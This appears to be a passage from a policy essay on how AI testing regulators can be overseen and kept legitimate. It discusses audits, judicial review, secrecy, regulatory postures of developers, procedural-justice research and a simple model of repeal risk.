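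Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), legal scholars at Georgetown University, argue in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* that an agency needs more than a basis in law and correct procedure to be legitimate, since a law can permit cruelty or favouritism. In their view, an accountable agency must report to the president and Congress and also tell the public what it is doing or has chosen not to do, what information it relies on and how it proceeds. They doubt that disclosure alone gets faults corrected, so their definition of oversight includes set consequences for officials who depart seriously from their mandate.

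One of their proposals is an information commission that would routinely publish material about agencies without waiting for requests. Another is an Office of Government Integrity, which would look for misuse of government technology and data. To prevent abuse by the new office, they would limit it to read-only access to other agencies' systems, deny it direct access to citizens' personal data, and keep permanent logs of everything it did. The office could alert the White House, Congress and the public, but could not block another agency's actions.

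This limit fits poorly with their view that oversight needs consequences, because someone else would have to impose them. They accept it because a watchdog that can stop agencies can also paralyse them. The limit may also help the proposal survive in court, because *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided a few weeks after they wrote, left open whether Congress can protect officials who only investigate and inform.

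### Audits and complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of watching an agency. In a "police patrol", overseers inspect a sample of the agency's work for trouble, while with a "fire alarm" they wait for someone to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer fire alarms, which take it little effort and draw its attention to what voters care about.

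Complaints about AI testing will mostly come from one side. A developer whose model fails a test complains the same day, but the people a wrongly approved model might harm do not know they are in danger. In the model above, complaints would help move an agency that wants 9 back toward the bargain, but would do little about an agency head who wants 1. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps somewhat, because evaluators know when a superior has overruled them.

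Catching leniency therefore requires active checks, such as having auditors rerun the tests on a random sample of approved models. In American agencies, inspectors general do much of this kind of work. Cohen and colleagues report that the Trump administration dismissed most of them, and that even before the dismissals, inspectors had some incentive to follow the preferences of the government in office.

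Auditors also need to compare each year's decisions with the standard that the legislature first approved. Suppose evaluators each year accept a risk 10 per cent higher than the year before. An auditor who checks only against the previous year's decisions sees a small change every time, but after ten years the accepted risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times, the original. A comparison with the original standard would also have revealed what was happening to the shuttle's seals.

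### Reasons and courts

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast concluded that legislators should control agencies in advance, because reversing an agency's decisions afterwards is so hard. If an agency must announce a policy change before making it, legislators have a chance to object, attach conditions to the budget or mobilise the companies affected. Requiring advance notice works less well when an agency quietly stops doing something.

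A duty to give reasons can also restrain a new government. In 1981, under President Ronald Reagan, the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. Justice William Rehnquist, in a partial dissent, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reconsider costs and benefits, as long as it kept to the law and the evidence. Taken together, the two opinions allow voters to give an agency new priorities but still require its officials to show how the evidence supports what they do.

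Officials can write persuasive reasons for a decision they made on other grounds. The duty to give reasons also applies mainly to binding decisions. The US testing centre makes no binding rules, so a court would probably decline to review its failure to publish a report.

For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they decide for themselves what the statute means. This removes one of the model's assumptions, because officials who want 9 can no longer reach 7 by stretching the wording of a law that judges read as requiring 6. Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency, for example by letting it define "dangerous capability". Judges then check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that power and reasoned sensibly.

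Overruling *Chevron* makes it harder for agencies to respond to new problems. Suppose Congress passes an AI law in 2027 and an unforeseen danger appears in 2030. Under *Chevron*, the agency might have interpreted the law broadly enough to cover it. Now the agency may have to wait for Congress to act, so stricter control of bureaucratic drift can produce more policy drift.

Judicial review is also lopsided, because a developer can challenge an agency that goes beyond the law, but a worried citizen can seldom force a passive agency to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. In the model, courts would therefore restrain the officials who want 9 more than the president who wants 1.

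Cohen and colleagues would further loosen courts' control over agencies that face new and uncertain threats. They want Congress to tell judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of incomplete evidence if its response is proportionate, and to postpone some appeals until the agency takes a later regulatory step. This would suit AI, where proof of a danger may come too late. But the change would also make it easier for anxious officials to exceed what Congress wanted, so it would need to be paired with regular audits.

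### Expiry dates

Expiry dates help when officials have moved away from the bargain or technology has made it outdated, but they make coalitional drift easier. In the earlier example, the agency holds policy at 7 and its officials are protected from dismissal. If the law expires, policy falls to 0. A president who wants 1 would rather have 0 than anything above 2, and so can veto every renewal above 2. Unless Congress can override the veto, it has to accept a law of at most 2, although both chambers want far more.

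Legislators could instead strengthen an ordinary review clause by guaranteeing themselves a vote every two years on changing the law. Politicians could still deliberately neglect the law, as Hacker described, but they would have to do so on the record.

### Publication and secret findings

Most of these controls depend on information. Audits can uncover leniency, but a legislature will rarely act on one that nobody has read. ABC News compares the testing centre with the federal agency for road safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Car buyers can use the results and criminals gain nothing from them, but a report that one AI model is the best at breaking into hospital computers could help a criminal choose one.

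Officials tend to keep more secret than safety requires. The Trump administration has kept its voluntary testing framework from the public, although companies have to know its contents to take part. In September, the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for the documents, then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Two Democratic senators also wanted to know how far the industry had influenced the text (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Outsiders cannot check the framework for industry capture without reading it.

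American surveillance law shows how far the meaning of a legal standard can shift in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism case. From 2006 a court that sat in secret allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of a vast number of ordinary Americans' phone calls on this basis. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that people would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying why. Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection of this kind.

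That programme had overseers with security clearance throughout, so letting a few legislators see secret AI findings is not enough. Its officials kept their interpretation of the law secret, as well as the names of suspects. AI regulators should publish the standard they apply, at least in general terms, even when they must withhold the test questions or a working attack. The UK institute's report on its Zero Energy test gave success rates, times and costs, which are more useful to a member of Parliament than to a hacker.

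Someone other than the testers should decide what stays secret. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Congress could let a judge or inspector with security clearance review those choices, and make secrecy lapse after a fixed period unless the reviewer extends it. Google's security team Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Some AI findings would need to stay secret longer, especially those about open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

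Other figures could be public from the start. The centre could report each quarter how many models it tested, how many crossed the threshold and how often a political appointee overruled an evaluator. Publishing that last figure would not help anyone attack a hospital, and a sudden rise in it would give Congress a reason to send in auditors.

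## When people no longer regard the rules as theirs

Publishing how often political appointees overrule evaluators helps only if someone outside the agency cares enough to look. People may not care enough if they are alienated from the regulator's rules, meaning that they obey or live under the rules without regarding them as their own.

Alienation differs from disagreement, distrust and disobedience, although it may accompany any of them. An engineer who spends months trying to get a required safety test shortened disagrees with the rule, but treats it as a shared standard that she can help to improve. A campaigner who distrusts the officials may want someone better to enforce the rule because he cares about it. A driver who speeds and feels guilty has disobeyed a rule that he accepts. But a compliance officer might run the same safety test on time for ten years, with no complaint about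 the officials, and see it only as something the officials want done. A regulator that measured its success by counting violations would not detect this officer's alienation.

### Hart's sheep

H. L. A. Hart explained what officials and their secondary rules add to shared norms. He also showed how little everyone else has to contribute to a legal system.

1. A legal system exists if people generally obey its valid rules, and if its officials accept the rules for identifying, changing and applying the law as common standards for their work.
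2. Obeying a rule does not require accepting it. People may obey out of fear or inertia, without thinking the conduct right or criticising anyone who behaves differently.
3. So a legal system can exist even if only its officials accept its rules as standards.
4. So it can persist while most of the people it governs stand outside it.

Hart wrote that such a society "might be deplorably sheeplike; the sheep might end in the slaughter-house", but saw little reason to deny that it had a legal system. He thought that people in a healthy society often accept the law as a common standard, even though many of them, perhaps most, have no general idea of how officials decide what counts as law.

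The last step is weaker than the others because a system that can exist may not last. Hart himself described legal systems breaking down, with courts still applying rules that the population had stopped obeying.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1999) starts from Hart's image in *All We Like Sheep*. Waldron explains that for legal positivists such as Hart, who think law need not meet any moral standard, the injustice of a legal system is not even a reason to treat it as a borderline case of law. Calling a regulator's rules "law" therefore gives the people under them no assurance that the rules are just. Waldron also disagrees with the historian E. P. Thompson, who argued that law must seem just, and so must sometimes be just, to help a ruling class keep its position. Thompson may be right where rulers rely on persuasion, but law doesn't need to seem just to people who obey out of habit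 or fear.

*Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals* (Green, 2008) argues that law is morally risky by its nature. Hart had warned that officials can oppress people whose support they don't need, a risk that doesn't arise in a community that lives by custom alone. Green adds that officials' rules may become "remote, technical, and arcane". Some people who ought to resist an injustice may also go along with it because the legal order benefits them. For instance, a developer that gets quick approvals from a weak regulator has little reason to complain that the regulator is weak.

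Green doesn't think officials can remove this risk by following the law more carefully. Lon Fuller blamed law's failures mostly on too little legality. Green thinks there can also be too much, and calls this vice "legalism". Legalism means valuing legality above other things a political system should provide, and letting law become remote from ordinary life.

Wilkinson (2010), in *Is law morally risky?*, replies that Hart's theory does not show that law is more alienating than custom, and that alienation depends on the social and political conditions that shape people's attitude to the law. Green also says that the extent of alienation varies from place to place, so the two disagree less than it seems. Both views suggest that alienation is a real danger for a new AI regulator, but one that officials can reduce.

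### A regulator that outsiders cannot follow

Suppose an AI regulator keeps its findings secret and uses a 600-page testing standard that only its own staff and developers' compliance teams understand. Officials accept the standard and companies obey it, so the arrangement meets Hart's two conditions. But hardly anyone else could say what the standard requires or whether a given model met it.

The public would have even less to do with the rules than the sheeplike citizens Hart described, who at least had to obey them. An AI testing rule applies to a handful of companies, so most people have nothing to obey, although they bear the risk if the rule is a bad one. Because they cannot show discontent by disobeying, the regulator could report perfect compliance every year while most of the country wanted a different rule.

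Technical rules don't have to alienate people. Few airline passengers could understand the rules for certifying an aircraft, but they can see that airliners rarely crash, and pilots' unions, journalists and accident investigators can study the rules for them. The 600-page standard would be tolerable if similar groups could examine it and the results. Secrecy is a more serious fault than complexity because it shuts out expert critics too. The American arrangements of 2026 are fairly close to the example, since they include a classified hacking benchmark and an unpublished testing framework, although the framework is voluntary.

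Employees of AI companies can also stop seeing the rules as theirs. If the compliance team tells an engineer to run a test and she doesn't know what it is for, she will probably run it. But if the model does something alarming that the test doesn't cover, she has less reason to report it than someone who understands which danger the regulator is worried about.

### How developers keep their distance

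The social psychologist Valerie Braithwaite studies how people position themselves toward an authority that can restrict them. (She is not the Braithwaite who helped devise the enforcement pyramid.) Her chapter in *Regulatory Theory* (2017) describes five "motivational postures", which researchers found among taxpayers, nursing-home managers and others. Each posture combines some degree of liking for the authority with some degree of willingness to defer to it. The examples in the last column are invented.

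| Posture | View of the regulator | What a developer might do about a required test |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Its mission is worthwhile | Run the test and report a danger that it misses |
| Capitulation | It is probably legitimate, and trouble is best avoided | Run the test as instructed |
| Resistance | It is doing its job unfairly or badly | Run the test while attacking it in public |
| Disengagement | It can be ignored | Carry on as before and leave letters unanswered |
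| Game playing | It is an opponent to beat | Relabel a new model as an update that needs no test |

Braithwaite regards resistance as healthy in a democracy, because people who resist are usually asking for fairer treatment. Disengagement and game playing are less common but more dangerous. People who take these stances have no respect for the institution and expect none from it, so listening to them politely is unlikely to win them over. Officials then need credible enforcement and enough support from the rest of society to make breaking the rule look wrong.

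A company that complies on paper can be hard to tell from one that is committed. In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite described nursing homes that followed required procedures while losing sight of their purpose, and called this "ritualism". An AI regulator could look for ritualism by checking whether a developer ever changes anything in response to test results. If each serious test has a 5 per cent chance of finding something that needs fixing, a conscientious developer would complete 50 tests without making a change only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Such a record would justify a closer look, though it would not prove ritualism.

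There is little evidence about which postures AI developers hold. Meta's public refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice looks like resistance. Anthropic and OpenAI also seemed resistant in the summer of 2026, when they complied with American intervention but complained about it. Their willingness to rebuild safeguards after British testers found flaws suggests some commitment, although it was also good for their products. A developer could probably satisfy California's law on paper by publishing a vague framework and keeping to it, but outsiders would struggle to prove that this was its aim.

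A large company may also have several postures at once, as when its lawyers resist a rule that its safety researchers support. Even very small businesses seem to have more than one. Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found that small-business taxpayers in New Zealand cooperated in some circumstances and defied the authorities in others.

Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart recall in *The threat of taxation* (2005) that when Australian nursing-home directors fell out with inspectors over procedure, relations usually recovered once the directors had time to adjust, but not where directors had lost hope in the whole system and its goals.

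The same study examined Australians who had invested in widely advertised tax schemes that the tax office later rejected. They felt more threatened by the tax office than other taxpayers did. Braithwaite and colleagues contrast them with someone who forgets to declare bank interest, who may grumble but recognises the mistake as a familiar kind of wrongdoing. The investors had no familiar wrongdoing to compare their case to, and many were offended at being called cheats. The published version drew on 3,253 randomly selected taxpayers and 2,292 who were in conflict with the tax office.

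Nearly every AI rule is new, so when officials rebuke a developer for breaking one, the developer may honestly not see what it did wrong. This is especially likely if officials intervene before publishing the standard, as they did in the United States in June 2026. Regulators therefore have reason to explain new rules at length and be lenient about the first minor breaches.

### The public and the data centres

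Most members of the public cannot argue with regulators directly, as companies can. Rose borrows the term "voice insecurity" from the scholar Marjan Ehsassi for people's sense that policymakers no longer hear them, and argues that society is building AI without the people it is meant for. If Rose is right, public discontent might appear wherever people do get a say.

US voters sided against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, in nearly every local ballot measure about them on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction in various ways. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

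People sometimes take out a grievance on the nearest available target. In 1989 Australia replaced free university education with loans that graduates repaid through the tax system. Valerie Braithwaite describes research by Eliza Ahmed in which students who thought the loans unjust, and were unhappy with their education, retaliated against the tax system by inflating work expenses or hiding income. An American who resents AI, and has never had a chance to vote on how companies test it, might similarly vote against a data centre.

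But the ballots are only indirect evidence about AI regulators. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which would be good reasons to reject a data centre even if it had nothing to do with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot and wants light testing may still oppose a data centre next door. The voters also lived in places where the issue had reached the ballot, so they don't represent the whole country. The bodies that test models have no say over where companies build, so a vote against construction doesn't show what voters think of those bodies.

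The votes may be evidence against alienation in one respect. People who campaign for a local rule, vote for it and win have good reason to regard it as theirs. But nobody offered them a similar choice about AI testing.

Comparing these votes with votes on warehouses or factories that use as much land and power would give better evidence. If data centres did much worse, hostility to AI would be a plausible explanation. Surveys could also ask people whether they regard the rules on AI as partly their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked something similar, whether decisions about AI represented people's views, but a person can feel unrepresented by company decisions without having any opinion of a regulator.

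### Does fair treatment make people comply?

One popular remedy for alienation is fair procedure. In another chapter of *Regulatory Theory*, the criminologist Kristina Murphy lists four elements that researchers usually look for: respect, neutral decisions, trustworthy motives, and a chance to speak before the authority decides. The theory is that people treated this way come to see the authority as legitimate, and so obey it even when they dislike a particular rule.

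The classic study is *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler. His team telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and asked about their views of the police and courts, their recent experiences with them, and how far they obeyed the law. A year later the team interviewed 804 of them again. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were more likely to say that they complied, and their view of that legitimacy depended on whether they thought procedures were fair. Personal morals and perceived legitimacy both mattered more to compliance than fear of being caught.

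The second round of interviews is the most useful part, because it let Tyler compare changes in attitude with changes in behaviour. But Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, points out that only 291 people in that round had recently had significant dealings with the police or courts. Hamilton warns that other causal explanations might fit the data equally well. For example, law-abiding people may tend to think well of the police. Hamilton also doubts that fair procedure can keep people loyal when they are short of food. An AI regulator likewise should not expect its record of courteous hearings to keep the public loyal after a disaster.

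Tyler relied on people's accounts of their own obedience, which are a weak measure, and his respondents were individuals, not companies. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) avoided both problems. Inspectors rated Australian nursing homes on 31 standards and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Of the 238 homes that still had the same director, about 200 answered a questionnaire about the fairness of the process. The study examined six aspects of fairness, including consistency, impartiality and respect for rights. Better compliance at the second inspection was associated with only one of them, the directors' sense that they had some control over the process because inspectors listened to them.

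Letting AI companies influence enforcement may improve compliance, but it can also lead to regulatory capture. The sensible compromise is to let developers challenge the facts, such as whether testers used the right version of a model, but not negotiate the acceptable level of risk.

Threats did not work much better in the same industry. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives and found some evidence that a higher chance of detection improves compliance, but none that likelier or harsher punishment does. Their organisations were small and faced a narrow range of penalties. A frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake and a large legal department may well calculate more carefully, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on fines alone.

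Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, asked professionals to respond to invented business situations. They found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only where managers had direct contact with the regulator. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a regulator with five or ten important developers can deal with each in person.

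The best way to test whether fair treatment has any effect is to assign it at random. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, did this in Tucson, Cambridge and Houston. The study covered 120 high-crime streets and 28 police officers. Half the officers received 40 hours of training in fair treatment and patrolled half of the streets. The others received a half-day course on patrolling high-crime streets and patrolled the rest. Observers who did not know which officers had the longer training rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions. Officers with the longer training gave people more chance to speak and were much less often disrespectful. They also made fewer arrests, crime on their streets fell relative to the other streets, and residents' views of police harassment and violence improved.

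This is strong evidence that training changes how officers behave. The reason crime fell is less clear, since fairer policing might reduce crime without changing anyone's view of the law. A systematic review summarised in *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* does not resolve this doubt. Across eight evaluations of police training, fairer treatment multiplied the odds of compliance and cooperation by 1.62. If half the people would have cooperated anyway, that raises the share to about 62 per cent. The estimated effect on perceived legitimacy, from seven evaluations, was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out chance.

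Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that people who feel fairly treated also tend to respect the law and obey it. They think researchers have not yet shown that treating people more fairly makes them more law-abiding, although they find some of the newer evidence on training encouraging. David Thacher, in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, is more sceptical and calls such causal relationships too weak and elusive to be a firm basis for policy. Krisztián Posch, whose doctoral thesis combines a Scottish policing trial with several experiments on online volunteers, finds more support for procedural justice theory.

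None of these trials involved an AI company, and a driver stopped by the police has little in common with a corporation negotiating over a model. An AI regulator should still explain its decisions to developers and hear their objections, because it will sometimes be wrong and they will sometimes know why. When it budgets for inspections, it should assume that treating developers respectfully will have only a modest effect on compliance.

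### Is acceptance by officials and firms enough?

Someone mainly worried about catastrophic AI might think that public alienation hardly matters, because the danger comes from a few developers. If competent officials apply good rules and those developers follow them, dangerous models stay off the market whether or not anyone else has heard of the rules. Medicines regulation, for example, works tolerably well although most patients could not describe the legal requirements for a clinical trial.

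This objection is right about the short run. The usual reply is that rules without wider support are easy to evade and repeal. Evasion depends mostly on attitudes inside the companies, so public support helps only indirectly, for example by making an engineer ashamed to hide a bad result. Repeal is the more serious problem. Valerie Braithwaite cites Marver Bernstein's 1955 study of American railway commissions. The commissions had expert knowledge and tried to be as impartial and aloof as courts, but they were so complex and remote that outsiders lost sight of their purpose, and governments dissolved them.

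Colorado recently repealed and replaced its pioneering AI law. Rose sees this as a sign that policymakers are struggling to keep up with technology. The repeal shows that an AI law can be short-lived, but not that public indifference ended this one. Businesses had opposed the law from the start, and a legislature may also replace a law because it was badly drafted.

A simple model shows when durability matters more than strictness. Let a rule remove a share *s* of each year's risk while it is in force, and let *r* be the chance that politicians repeal it at the end of any year. If they never bring it back, the risk it can be expected to remove over *n* years, measured in years' worth of risk, is

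*s* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) / *r*.

A strict rule that few people understand might remove 80 per cent of the risk but have a 30 per cent chance of repeal each year. A milder rule that many people would defend might remove 50 per cent of the risk and have a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year.

| Period | Risk removed by the strict rule | Risk removed by the milder rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.36 | 0.98 |
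| 4 years | 2.03 | 1.85 |
| 5 years | 2.22 | 2.26 |
| 10 years | 2.59 | 4.01 |

The strict rule does better for four years, and the milder rule overtakes it in the fifth. So people who expect the worst danger very soon have a reasonable case for relying on officials and developers, but people who expect it to last for decades should care more about public support. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much public support reduces the chance of repeal.

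Most Americans already want stricter AI rules, so they are unlikely to demand the repeal of a good one, but they might not notice when a company asks for its repeal. To guard against this, a regulator needs enough outsiders, such as researchers, insurers, unions and local reporters, who understand the rule and would object publicly if it disappeared. It doesn't need millions of enthusiasts. A regulator would have very few such outsiders if its standard ran to 600 pages and its findings were secret.
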